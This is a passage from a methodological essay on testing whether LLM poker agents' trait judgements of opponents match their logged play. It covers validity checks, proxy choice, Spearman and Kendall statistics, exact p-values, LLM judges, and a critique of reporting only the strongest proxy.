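| Risk tolerance | 0.9 | **1.0** | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Bluff frequency | 0.9 | 1.0 | **0.7** | 0.6 |
| Showdown propensity | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | **0.6** |

The bold correlations average 0.8, but so do the other twelve, which means the agent has formed one opinion of each player and recorded it under all four traits. An analyst who computed only the bold figures might conclude that the agent had judged four traits well.

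Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a check for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They measured several traits by several methods and compared all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate with each other more strongly than either correlates with measures of other traits. Here the agent's scores are one method and the game log is another, so each bold figure should be the highest in its row and its column. The 1.0 for risk tolerance is the highest in its row, but every other figure in its column is also 1.0, so the entry rate matches the other scores as well as it matches risk tolerance.

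Campbell and Fiske also wanted two methods' measures of the same trait to correlate more strongly than one method's measures of different traits. For example, the scores an agent gives for aggressiveness should correlate more strongly with the raise rate than with the scores it gives for risk tolerance. They thought most research on individual differences failed this test. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on traits such as honesty and courtesy. The ratings for those two traits correlated 0.74 with each other, but the honesty ratings correlated only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The children seem to have judged one another mostly on a general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect.

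The same problem may affect the TriEx results. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a low fold rate was the best match for three of the five traits: aggressiveness, risk tolerance and showdown propensity. The model may have based all three judgements on one impression of how often each player folds. Or it may have judged the traits separately, and the traits occurred together in these five programs, since a maniac raises more, enters more pots and folds less than a tight-passive player.

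The full table of correlations can separate these explanations only if the statistics rank the players differently. In the invented example, most of the difference in ranking comes from the loose-passive and tight-aggressive players. If the only players were the maniac, the loose-aggressive player and the tight-passive player, raise rate and entry rate would rank them identically, and we couldn't tell which statistic the agent had noticed.

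Later researchers developed more elaborate statistical models for such tables. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of Campbell and Fiske's method, notes that these models often fail to converge and that researchers disagree on how to specify them. With so few opponents, comparing the rows and columns by eye is probably the best an analyst can do.

### When the record misleads

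Many statistics depend on how often a player had the chance to act. Suppose two players each make 100 decisions. The first faces 10 bets and folds to 5 of them, while the second faces 80 and folds to 20. The second player folds four times as often as a share of all decisions (20% against 5%), but the first folds twice as often as a share of bets faced (50% against 25%). The share of bets faced is the better guide to who gives up easily, although the first player's figure is based on only ten bets.

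The same thing happens outside poker. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to compute statistics such as cooperation and retaliation rates in 24 games. Some of these are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. One of its fixed-strategy players, tit-for-tat, normally starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Over 100 rounds against a player that always defects, tit-for-tat would cooperate only once, and its 1% cooperation rate would make it look almost as hostile as its opponent. A better proxy is how often it cooperates after the other player has cooperated, but this can't be measured against an opponent that never cooperates.

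A player's seat also affects the entry rate, because players who act later know more about what the others have done. The reference strategy that Singla and colleagues use for six-player tables enters 22% of hands from the earliest seat and 45% from the dealer's seat, where the player acts last after the flop. Seats rotate, so this effect evens out over a long game, but it may not over twenty or thirty hands.

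Stack size also matters. In *Poker Arena*, players began each session with $1,000, and the larger blind rose from $10 to $100 over twenty hands. A $1,000 stack was therefore worth 100 big blinds at the start but only 10 by the end, when a single raise could commit most of it. A higher raise rate in the last hands might be due mainly to the blinds rather than the player. Wang and colleagues kept the blinds fixed and started every match with 300 big blinds, which makes their records easier to compare, though stacks could still grow or shrink within a match.

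Luck with the cards also affects how often a player raises. *Game Arena* reduced this effect with duplicate poker, in which players replay the same deals with their cards swapped. An analyst can also use the log to compare players only on hands of similar strength.

Even with none of these problems, a short record is noisy. If a player's true raise rate is p and the decisions are independent, the rate observed over n decisions has a standard error of

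√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a true rate of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.07 over 30 decisions and 0.01 over 1,500. The observed rate will usually fall within two standard errors of the true one, so over 30 decisions it could easily be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.35. If two players have true rates of 0.20 and 0.30, their observed rates will be tied or in the wrong order more than a fifth of the time after 30 decisions each, but almost never after 1,500.

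Those numbers are close to the scale of TriEx, which has 30 hands in a match and 1,500 in the whole experiment. A player normally makes at least one decision per hand, and often more, but decisions within a hand are not independent. A player with two aces, for example, may raise three times because of the same cards. Treating such decisions as separate evidence makes the estimated standard error too small. It is safer to repeatedly draw random samples of whole hands from the record, with replacement, and see how much the rate varies between samples.

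Rare actions need much longer records. Grok 4 had the best bluffing score in *Poker Arena*, but it attempted only six bluffs in 1,000 hands, and four succeeded. A 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 30% to 90%. Singla and colleagues treat the score as low-confidence below 20 attempts. Testing beliefs about bluffing will therefore probably take thousands of hands, or opponents that bluff often.

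### Which players should the agent judge?

Using fixed-strategy players solves much of the noise problem. Because their policies don't change, the experimenter can run each program for another 100,000 hands and measure its rates almost exactly, as long as the other players at the table stay similar. The designer also knows in advance how some of the programs should rank. Wang and colleagues defined their five programs by statistics such as entry rate, pre-flop raise rate and aggression factor, which gives a reference order for looseness and aggression. The experimenter still has to estimate risk tolerance and showdown propensity from play.

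These players are a limited test because they are few and exaggerated. Telling a maniac from a tight-passive player is easy, and an agent that can do only that may still rank five such types well. A good result with them shows that the agent notices large differences, but not that it could tell apart two competent players, one of whom bluffs slightly too often.

Other language models are more realistic opponents, and their styles differ. In *Poker Arena*, entry rates ran from 14.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 32.0% for GPT-5.4. But their play can shift. *Interactive Benchmarks* found that models changed which hands they entered when the table included players they could exploit, so a model's entry rate depends partly on its opponents. Singla and colleagues compared each model's style in the seven hands after a bad loss with its usual style. By their weighted measure, entry rate and aggression factor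 changed by roughly 11% to 13%, though seven-hand windows also pick up noise. They also report that the models' versions drifted during the 27 days of data collection.

If a player adapts, a record long enough to measure a rate well may also be long enough for the player's behaviour to change, but a shorter record may be mostly noise.

Copies of one model may play too similarly for agents to tell them apart. Lin and Hou's players were all Claude Sonnet 4, and the average entry rate was 35% or 36% in every condition. Individual agents may have differed more than these averages do, but over a session of 100 hands each agent's rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences would be hard to distinguish from chance. Lin and Hou ask what real differences there were for the agents to detect. Their agents labelled other players inaccurately, perhaps partly because the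 players were so alike.

Telling copies of one model to play different characters may not make them behave differently. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) gave models such as GPT-4o short personality descriptions and had them set priorities for a board game similar to Risk. When the models set the priorities directly, the personalities made little difference. The priorities varied more when the models first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a formula converted the answers into priorities. These models are older than current ones, but an experimenter who relies on personas should still check that the players behave differently.

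The same experiment suggests a better source of opponents. Its players' priorities were numbers fixed before the game, and the software chose moves at random with probabilities proportional to those numbers. Licato and colleagues selected 50 personas from 175,000 that varied widely on five rated features. A poker experimenter could build programs in the same way, with one setting for how many hands a program enters and another for how often it raises when it enters. Five values of the first (15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%) and four of the second (10%, 30%, 50% and 70%) give twenty players.

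This grid also deals with the problem of a single impression. It pairs every entry rate with every raising rate, so the two are unrelated across the twenty programs. An agent that noticed only how many hands each player entered would do no better than chance at ranking the players by how often they raise when they enter. Selecting for a wide spread on each trait, as Licato and colleagues did, does not guarantee this, because the traits may still be correlated. Twenty players will not fit at one table, so the experimenter has to divide them among tables with similar opponents.

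Agents should not know the list of types if the experiment is about inferring them, because choosing from a list is easier than noticing a pattern that nobody has described. Agents in *EpiAgent* (2026) play Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, and have the easier task because the prompt tells them that players come in four types.

A sensible design would use graded programs as opponents for the main test, then repeat it with several language models. If the agent does well only against the programs, the analyst can check whether the models' play changed before concluding that the agent cannot work out how they play.

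### A protocol written before play

An analyst who chooses the proxy after seeing the results can often find one that fits by chance, so the choices belong in a dated document written before the first hand. This example covers two traits, for agents that state their beliefs after watching 20 hands:

| | Aggressiveness | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the agent | How readily does this player put pressure on others by betting or raising? | How willing is this player to enter a hand with poor cards? |
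| Proxy | Bets and raises ÷ (bets + raises + calls + folds), all betting rounds | Hands entered ÷ hands dealt, counting only the weaker half of starting hands |
| Expected sign | Positive | Positive |
| Time window | Hands 21 to 1,520 | Hands 21 to 1,520 |
| Exclusions | Checks, including those the software records as calls; decisions at which the player could not legally raise | Hands that ended before the player had to act |
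| Minimum record | 200 decisions | 200 weak starting hands |

Risk tolerance can mean several things, so the question specifies one. The agent can still be wrong about the player, but a mismatch between its answer and the player's behaviour is less likely to come from a different understanding of the term. The proxy counts only weak starting hands so that a player dealt a run of good cards does not look reckless.

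If some opponents are language models, the protocol should also exclude moves that the software made for them. *Poker Arena* folds automatically for a model that takes more than two minutes. TriEx changes an attempted check to a fold when the model is facing a bet, and an attempted raise to a call when raising is impossible. Counting these moves would make a slow or careless model look tight or passive.

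The protocol also needs a rule for players who fall short of the minimum record. Dropping them removes noisy rates, but the players with the fewest decisions are often the tightest, so dropping them also narrows the range of players the agent has to rank. With fixed-strategy players, it is better to keep dealing hands until everyone reaches the minimum. If the analyst later thinks of a better proxy, they can write it into a new protocol and test it on new hands.

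## Measuring agreement with a rank correlation

Once the proxy is fixed, the analyst has two lists for each trait: the agent's scores for the players and the players' rates from the log. Spearman's rho measures how closely the lists agree on the order of the players. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

### Working it out for five players

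To compute rho, rank the players from highest to lowest on each list. For each player, take the difference d between the two ranks and square it. With n players,

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The table uses the invented raise rates from the previous section and adds invented scores for aggressiveness.

| Player | Raise rate | Rank by raise rate | Agent's score | Rank by score | d² |
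|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maniac | 50% | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Loose-aggressive | 35% | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| Tight-aggressive | 15% | 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |
| Loose-passive | 8% | 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 |
| Tight-passive | 4% | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 0 |

The agent has swapped two neighbours, so Σd² is 2. With five players, n(n² − 1) is 120, and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because the formula squares the differences, big misplacements lower rho far more than small ones. If the agent had instead swapped the maniac and the tight-passive player, Σd² would be 32 and rho would be −0.6.

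A rank correlation suits trait scores because they have no unit and it uses only their order. An ordinary correlation between scores and raise rates would also depend on the spacing of the scores. It would treat the step from 0.5 to 0.6 as equal to the step from 0.8 to 0.9, but the prompt contains no instruction to use the scale that way.

But ranks also discard information that a poker player would care about. An agent that scored the five players 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, in the right order, would get a rho of 1 while believing that the tight-passive player was nearly as aggressive as the maniac. Rho also ignores the size of the gaps in behaviour, so swapping players who raise 15% and 8% of the time lowers it as much as swapping players who raise 50% and 35%. The scores and rates are worth publishing alongside the correlation so that readers can see which mistakes the agent made.

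### Ties and Kendall's tau

Agents often give two players the same score. Tied players usually get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, so two players tied for second and third both get 2.5. The short formula is slightly inaccurate when there are ties, so the analyst should use the general definition of Spearman's rho, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks.

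In the TriEx results, Grok-3-Mini's scores for bluff frequency had a correlation of 0.8721 with the bluff attempt rate. This result must involve a tie, because a rank correlation across five players with no ties is always a multiple of 0.1. A single tied pair, in either the scores or the rates, would account for the figure.

Heavy ties can make a vague belief look better than it is. If an agent gives the maniac 0.9 and every other player 0.5, its rho with the raise rate is 0.71, although it has distinguished only one player from the rest. An agent that chose the most aggressive player at random would pick the maniac one time in five. If every player gets the same score, rho is undefined because there is no order to compare.

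Kendall's tau is an alternative that is easier to explain. It is the number of pairs of players that the two lists order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Five players make ten pairs. If the two lists differ only in the order of two neighbouring players, nine pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 0.8. A tau of 0.8 means the agent would order a randomly chosen pair of players correctly 90% of the time.

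Tau is usually closer to zero than rho for the same data, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another. Tau also penalises a single large misplacement less. If the agent ranks the maniac last, when he should be first, and has the other four in the right order, rho is 0 and tau is 0.2. Either measure is suitable for most purposes, as long as the analyst chooses it in advance.

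### How often would guessing do as well?

A rho of 0.9 is not very surprising with only five players. If the agent's scores were unrelated to how the players played, each of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders would be equally likely. One matches the true order exactly, four differ from it by one swap of neighbours, and three differ by two separate swaps of neighbours. *A175929*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives the complete counts.

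The p-value is the probability that guessing would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one observed. A two-sided p-value includes both positive and negative correlations of at least that strength. The table compares the exact values with the approximation that most software uses.

| Rho | Orders out of 120 with exactly this rho | Exact two-sided p | Approximate two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
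| 1.0 | 1 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.233 | 0.188 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 0.350 | 0.285 |

For example, of the 120 possible orders, five have a rho of 0.9 or more and another five have −0.9 or less, so the exact p-value for 0.9 is 10/120, or 0.083. At the common threshold of 0.05, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant.

The approximation converts rho into

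t = rho × √((n − 2) / (1 − rho²))

and compares the result with Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a smooth curve that fits well in large samples. With five players, a rho of 0.9 gives a t of 3.58 and a p-value of 0.037, less than half the exact figure. For a perfect correlation t is infinite and the p-value is zero, which can't be right, since a guesser would get a perfect or perfectly reversed order twice in 120 tries.

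SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes this approximation by default, but its documentation warns that the p-value is accurate only above about 500 observations. For smaller samples it suggests a permutation test, which recomputes the correlation for every possible pairing of the two lists. The worked example in SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient* uses measurements from seven livers, with a rho of 0.7. Its one-sided p-value is 0.040 by the approximation and 0.046 by the exact test. That difference is small, but with five observations the choice of method can move a result across the usual significance threshold. Wang and colleagues report p-values of 0.0374 for correlations of 0.9 and 0.0000 for perfect correlations, and both match the approximation.

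An analyst who fixed the expected sign before play can use a one-sided test, which counts only correlations in that direction. A rho of 0.9 then has an exact p-value of 5/120, or 0.042, and a rho of 0.8 has a p-value of 0.067. Even a strong correlation in the opposite direction, such as −0.9 when the expected sign was positive, counts as a failure.

Adding even a few players makes significance much easier to reach. With four players, even a perfect ranking has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so the test can never reach 0.05. With six, an agent can swap two separate pairs of adjacent players in the ranking and still get a p-value of 0.033. With twenty, a rho of about 0.45 is enough to reach 0.05.

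A high p-value doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are wrong, either. By a standard approximation, which is rough for so few players, a rho of 0.9 from five players has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.99. Five players are therefore too few to distinguish an agent whose beliefs closely match how the others act from one whose beliefs barely match. The same rho from twenty players has an interval from about 0.75 to 0.96.

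### Count the opponents, not the hands

The n in these formulas is the number of players the agent ranks. TriEx had 1,500 hands, plenty for measuring each program's raise rate, but only five raise rates to rank. Longer play makes each measured rate more precise but does not increase n.

An analyst can accidentally overstate the evidence by pooling profiles from repeated matches. Suppose the analyst saves the profiles after each of fifty matches and puts all 250 pairs of scores and rates into one correlation. If the agent swaps the same two neighbouring ranks every time, rho is still about 0.9, but the software calculates the p-value with n = 250 and reports a value that is practically zero. If the agent carried its profiles over between matches, the 250 pairs contain one judgement counted fifty times.

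A better design is to start the agent with blank profiles in every match and reshuffle the players' names and seats, so that each match is a new attempt at ranking the same five programs. An average rho of 0.9 over fifty such attempts would rule out luck as the explanation for how the agent ranks those five, but it wouldn't show that the agent could rank five others, especially less exaggerated ones.

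The same caution applies to adding more agents. If six models ranked the same five players by guessing independently, the chance that all six would reach a rho of at least 0.9 would be (5/120)⁶, or about one in 190 million. But the models may have watched the same hands, so a lucky run of cards for one player would mislead them all. They have also learned poker vocabulary from similar text, and may share a habit such as scoring the first player on the list highest. Any of these could make the six rankings agree with one another and, by chance, with the log.

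A cautious analyst can average the six models' ranks for each player and test the average once, with n still equal to five, or shuffle the players' behavioural records in the same way for all six models, which preserves whatever the models have in common. There are still only 120 possible shuffles. Adding models can help test whether the result generalises to other models, but testing whether it generalises to other opponents requires more opponents.

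When the opponents are spread over several tables, an agent may score players it has never seen together on slightly different scales, so the analyst can compute rho separately at each table and average the results. If an agent ranks five players at random, rho has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average over four such tables with different players has a standard deviation of 0.25, so an average of about 0.5 would be unlikely to arise by chance. For an exact test, the analyst shuffles players only within each table.

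### How quickly the orderings settled in TriEx

Wang and colleagues also used rho to follow beliefs over time. In each round, they compared the agents' ordering of the fixed-strategy players with how those programs were built to play, and they plotted the average correlation for two traits. The orderings for aggressiveness settled quickly and in much the same way across the six models, but the models increasingly diverged on risk tolerance.

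The result for aggressiveness is what one would hope for, since raising is easy to see and the word describes it fairly directly. But some of the settling would happen with almost any agent, because the prompt summarised each player's long-term statistics, which change less and less as hands accumulate. After 200 decisions, one more can move a player's raise rate by at most half a percentage point. A program that copied the raise rate from the summary would also settle quickly, and plotting its curve next to the agents' would show how much the agents added.

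An agent's ranking can also be stable but wrong, as when an agent decides early that the loose-passive player is the most aggressive and never changes its mind. Stability and accuracy therefore need separate measures. We can measure stability by correlating the agent's current ranking with its ranking ten hands ago, and accuracy by correlating its current ranking with the ranking from the log.

A low or erratic correlation is harder to interpret for risk tolerance because the correct order is unclear. Wang and colleagues attribute the divergence to differences in how the models interpret risk. Alternatively, some models may have had no stable concept of risk, so their scores varied inconsistently.

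Comparing the models' rankings directly could help separate the two explanations. Six models make fifteen pairs, and the rho for each pair can be calculated without a behavioural proxy. If each model gives nearly the same ranking in every fresh match, but different models give different rankings, the models probably use the word differently. If a model's ranking changes from match to match, it may not be using the word with any definite meaning. An average curve can't show how the models differ, because an average rho of 0.5 could come from six models at 0.5, or from three at 1 and three at 0.

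### Unusual, but in which direction?

Lin and Hou ran two tests on their agents' 56 labels and got different results. The agents got the direction right 31 times (55.4%), but random guessing would land at least this far from 50% about half the time (p = 0.50). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 68%, so the agents could be moderately good at this or no better than chance. The test of emphasis, which ignores direction, gave stronger evidence of agreement, with a rho of 0.36 (p = 0.005). Lin and Hou base their conclusion that the notes track real behaviour on this second test.

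An invented table of three players, whose average raise rate is 20%, shows how the two results can come apart:

| Player | Raise rate | Departure from average | Agent's label | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | +16 points | "very passive" | Wrong |
| B | 21% | +1 point | "slightly aggressive" | Right |
| C | 3% | −17 points | "total maniac" | Wrong |

The most emphatic label goes to the player furthest from the average and the mildest to the player closest to it, so the correlation between emphasis and distance from the average is 1. If the analyst keeps the signs, so that "very passive" counts as a large negative score and "total maniac" as a larger positive one, the correlation is −1.

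An agent could plausibly make such mistakes. Player C might fold for forty hands and then twice bet everything with a pair of aces. An agent that remembers the bets but forgets the folds would notice that C is unusual, but wrongly conclude that C is aggressive rather than cautious. Or the agent may be using "aggressive" in a sense that fits the aggression factor but not the raise rate.

We can't tell from the two overall figures whether this happened. The 31 labels with the right direction might include 15 of the 19 most emphatic labels, which are about a third of the total, and 16 of the other 37. In that case the agents read the extreme players well (79% correct) but were guessing about the ordinary ones (43%), and Lin and Hou's conclusion would be sound. But the 31 could also include 10 of the 19 and 21 of the 37, which would mean the agents were guessing the direction even for the players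 they described most forcefully. We could distinguish these cases by reporting the accuracy separately for strong and weak labels, or by using a correlation that keeps the signs.

The p-value of 0.005 is also probably too small. The notes came from ten sessions with three players each, so the 56 labels describe at most 30 players, and many must be second labels for the same player. If the 56 labels carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, a rho of 0.36 has a p-value of about 0.05. The players at a table are also linked, because their differences from the table's average must add up to zero. If one player raises 50% of the time and the others 20%, the average is 30%, and the two ordinary players both count as passive. Lin and Hou acknowledge that hands within a session are not fully independent, and they did not correct for running several tests.

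Copies of one model may play so alike that even an excellent observer would score not much above 50% on direction. This could partly explain the agents' result, but the result still isn't evidence that their beliefs are accurate.

At most, the emphasis test supports the claim that the agents had some sense of which players were unusual. In poker, that ability is not much use alone. An agent should bluff more against a player who folds too often and less against one who calls too often. If it knows that a player is extreme but has the direction backwards, it will adapt the wrong way and would do better to treat that player as average.

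### Should a language model judge the match?

A researcher can also show a language model the agent's beliefs and the players' statistics and ask how well the two match, instead of computing a correlation. Wang and colleagues tried this for aggressiveness and risk tolerance, using the same six models that had played as judges. The judge saw the agent's scores and the corresponding statistics for several opponents at once. It had to classify the agent's ranking of each opponent as too high, too low or about right, then score the overall match from 0 to 1.

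The prompt explained how to compare the ranks, so the question about direction mostly required sorting two short lists. All six judges did this well, but their overall scores were much less consistent. The last column shows the rank correlation, over many such cases, between a judge's overall scores and how close the two rankings actually were.

| Judge | Directions correct | Rank agreement of overall scores |
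|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.9% | 0.72 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 94.8% | 0.68 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 97.8% | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.3% | 0.42 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 99.2% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 0.12 |

A judge's accuracy on direction was barely related to the quality of its overall scores. Grok-3-Mini was nearly perfect on direction, but its overall scores were only weakly related to the severity of the mismatch. Llama-4-Maverick made the most mistakes about direction but had the second-best overall scores. The prompt defined only the ends of the scale, "very aligned" and "very misaligned", so each judge had to use its own method of combining several small errors into one number. A judge that gives almost every profile the same middling score also produces many ties, which may partly explain Qwen3-32B's poor results.

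Some of the inconsistency was between traits. DeepSeek-V3.2's rank agreement was 0.48 for aggressiveness and 0.52 for risk tolerance, but only 0.42 when Wang and colleagues pooled the two. The most likely reason is that it scored one trait more generously than the other, so a 0.7 for aggressiveness meant a different size of mismatch than a 0.7 for risk tolerance.

When the window of play used to compute the statistics grew from 5 to 10, rank agreement rose for all six judges, with the largest rise for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 0.42 to 0.64. When the window grew from 10 to 15, agreement fell for four of them. Qwen3-32B's agreement never rose above 0.15.

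Wang and colleagues conclude that judges are reliable for categories and comparisons but unreliable for absolute scores. The evidence for categories is good, at least when the judge is given both lists. But in the worst cases, the judges' overall scores failed even as a ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.12, a measure that is unaffected by differences in how a judge uses the scale. Newer models would probably do better.

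These percentages measure how accurate the judges were and don't show that the players' beliefs were accurate. A judge that correctly reports that every opponent is in the wrong place also gets 100%. If a researcher already has the scores and statistics as numbers, there is little reason to use a judge, because a few lines of code will compare the two rankings correctly every time.

A language model is more useful for beliefs in free text. It can read a note such as "gives up when pushed" and record that the agent expects this player to fold more than average when facing a bet. Like any other coder of the notes, it should not see the player's record. Ordinary code can then compare that expectation with the player's fold rate.

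## The error of reporting only the strongest proxy

Wang and colleagues report thirty rank correlations between agents' profiles and the play of the five fixed-strategy programs, one for each combination of six models and five traits. For each combination, they compared the agent's scores with several proxies for the trait, drawn from a predefined set of statistics, and published only the strongest correlation, positive or negative. With this post-hoc proxy selection, an agent that scored the players at random could get similarly impressive correlations.

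| Model | Aggressiveness | Risk tolerance | Bluff frequency | Calling-station tendency | Showdown propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Raise rate, 0.9 | Fold rate, −0.9 | Bluff success rate, −1.0 | Aggression factor, −0.8 | Fold rate, 0.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Fold rate, −0.9 | Fold rate, −0.8 | Raise rate, 0.8 | Calls ÷ folds, 0.8 | Fold rate, −0.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Raise rate, 0.7 | Raise rate, 0.7 | Bluff attempt rate, 0.9 | Aggression factor, −0.6 | Call rate, 0.7 |
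| Grok-3-Mini | Raise rate, 0.9 | Fold rate, −0.6 | Bluff attempt rate, 0.87 | Aggression factor, −0.9 | Call rate, 0.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Raise rate, 0.9 | Entry rate, 1.0 | Raise rate, 0.9 | Aggression factor, −0.8 | Call rate, 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fold rate, −0.9 | Entry rate, 0.9 | Bluff attempt rate, 0.8 | Aggression factor, −0.8 | Call rate, 0.5 |

Fourteen of the thirty correlations are 0.9 or stronger, and two of those are perfect. Wang and colleagues give a p-value of 0.0374 for the other twelve, which implies that each correlation covers five players, since six would have given 0.0145. But the exact p-value for five players is 0.083, so none of the twelve is significant, even before we correct for the selection of the strongest proxy.

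Wang and colleagues fixed the set of statistics in advance, so they could not keep adding new ones until one fitted. But they still chose from the set by looking at the results, and the p-values are calculated as if each chosen statistic had been the only candidate.

### How strong is the best of several guesses?

Suppose an agent's scores have nothing to do with how the players play. A single proxy then has a 10 in 120 chance of a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction. If there are k independent proxies, and each has a chance p of passing some threshold, the chance that at least one of them passes is

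1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) derives this formula for brain scans, where k can be in the thousands. With eight proxies and five players, the probability that the strongest correlation reaches 0.9 by chance is 1 − (110/120)⁸, or about 50%. The table compares the published correlations with what guessing would produce, ignoring signs and ties.

| Strongest correlation | Published results | Guessing, one proxy | Guessing, best of three | Guessing, best of eight |
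|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7% (2 of 30) | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.9 or more | 47% (14 of 30) | 8% | 23% | 50% |
| 0.8 or more | 77% (23 of 30) | 13% | 35% | 68% |
| 0.7 or more | 87% (26 of 30) | 23% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.6 or more | 93% (28 of 30) | 35% | 73% | 97% |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The published results are close to the last column in every row. An agent that guessed would score 0.81 on average if judged by the best of eight independent statistics, and the thirty published correlations also average 0.81.

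This doesn't show that the models were guessing, because eight independent proxies may be too many to assume. The strongest proxies reported include eight different statistics across all traits, but only two or three for any one trait. If Wang and colleagues used a separate, shorter list for each trait, the best of three is the fairer comparison, and the published correlations are clearly stronger than guessing would produce with three proxies.

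The statistics also overlap, because raise rate, call rate, fold rate, aggression factor and the ratio of calls to folds all come from the same counts of folds, calls and raises. The TriEx software records every decision as one of these three actions, so if the three rates cover all decisions, they add up to 100%, and any two determine the third and both ratios. A guesser therefore has fewer separate chances with eight overlapping statistics than with eight unrelated ones.

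How much the overlap between statistics reduces a guesser's chance of reaching 0.9 on at least one of them depends on how they rank these particular players, so the analyst has to compute it. With the invented rates used earlier for the five types of player and four statistics (entry rate, raise rate, bluff attempt rate and showdown rate), the chance is 27%, compared with 29% if the four were independent. The overlap therefore makes little difference here, even though three of the four statistics rank the players in quite similar orders.

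Overlap matters even less for perfect correlations. Each statistic adds two orders that count as perfect, its own and the reverse, unless another statistic ranks the players in the same or the opposite order. With eight statistics and no such duplicates, a guesser has a 16 in 120 chance, or 13%, of a perfect correlation with one of them.

One published result suggests that there may have been fewer than eight proxies, or that they may not have been independent. Llama-4-Maverick's best correlation for showdown propensity was only 0.3. The best of eight independent statistics would be that weak about once in 340 tries, though the chance of at least one such result among thirty is 9%.

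### Opposite results that both look like agreement

Of the behavioural measures, the fold rate correlated most strongly with the showdown scores of both DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, but the correlation was positive for DeepSeek (0.8) and negative for Gemini (−0.9). A selection rule that ignores signs counts both as strong agreement with behaviour, even though the two models must have ranked the players in nearly opposite orders.

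We can work out how nearly. If two rankings have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other can be at most

ab + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²).

With a at 0.8 and b at −0.9, the upper limit is −0.46. Correlations across five untied players come in steps of 0.1, so DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores correlated at −0.5 or lower, assuming the analysis used the same fold rates for both. By the same formula, if either model's scores correlated at 0.9 with the players' real willingness to stay in, the other model's scores would correlate negatively with it. So at least one of these two "strong" results comes from a model that was wrong about showdowns.

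The showdown rate is the natural proxy for showdown propensity, but it does not appear among the strongest proxies reported for any model. Either it was not in the set tested, or another proxy always fitted better. The second explanation would count against the profiles, because the prompt hinted at a statistic of this kind. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right when only the strongest proxies are published.

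DeepSeek's perfect negative correlation between bluff frequency and bluff success raises a similar problem, because an analyst could have explained a perfect positive one just as easily. Counting either sign as a success doubles the chance of succeeding by luck.

Ignoring signs can also change which model ranks first. When signs are ignored, DeepSeek has the highest average correlation across the five traits, at 0.88, and GPT-4.1-mini has the lowest, at 0.72. Counting DeepSeek's fold-rate result as a failure, with a value of −0.8, lowers its average to 0.56 and moves it from first to last. Wang and colleagues propose using the match between profiles and behaviour as one dimension of a benchmark for comparing models. A benchmark that took the strongest correlation regardless of sign could give a model a high score for getting a trait backwards.

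Wang and colleagues also conclude that beliefs about aggressiveness and bluffing match behaviour most closely (average correlation strengths of 0.87 and 0.88), while beliefs about showdown propensity match less well (0.68). But the more candidate statistics a trait has, the higher its strongest correlation will tend to be, even if the agents know nothing about the trait. The low figure for showdown propensity is also mostly due to two models, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-32B, and the average for the other four is 0.83. The conclusion is plausible, since raising is easier to see than willingness to reach a showdown, but these correlations are weak evidence for it.

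### Why the results are still some evidence

All six correlations for aggressiveness have the expected sign, positive for the raise rate and negative for the fold rate. If each sign were a coin flip, the chance of all six being as expected would be 1 in 64. Across all five traits, 28 of the 30 signs are what a poker player would predict. The exceptions are DeepSeek's results for showdowns and bluffing, and the bluffing result is only ambiguous.

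The models all judged the same five players, so these correlations are not 30 separate pieces of evidence, or even six. If the maniac raises most and folds least, one shared impression of the maniac can give many correlations the right sign. A single impression of how active each player was would not explain everything, because it would make the maniac look like a calling station too, and five models gave their highest calling-station scores to players with low aggression factors. Those models distinguished calling from raising, though the prompt had told them to.

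So the models probably did connect "aggressive" with raising. That is a modest achievement, because they had received a summary of each player's statistics, and we can't tell from the published correlations how closely the models' scores followed the raise rate.

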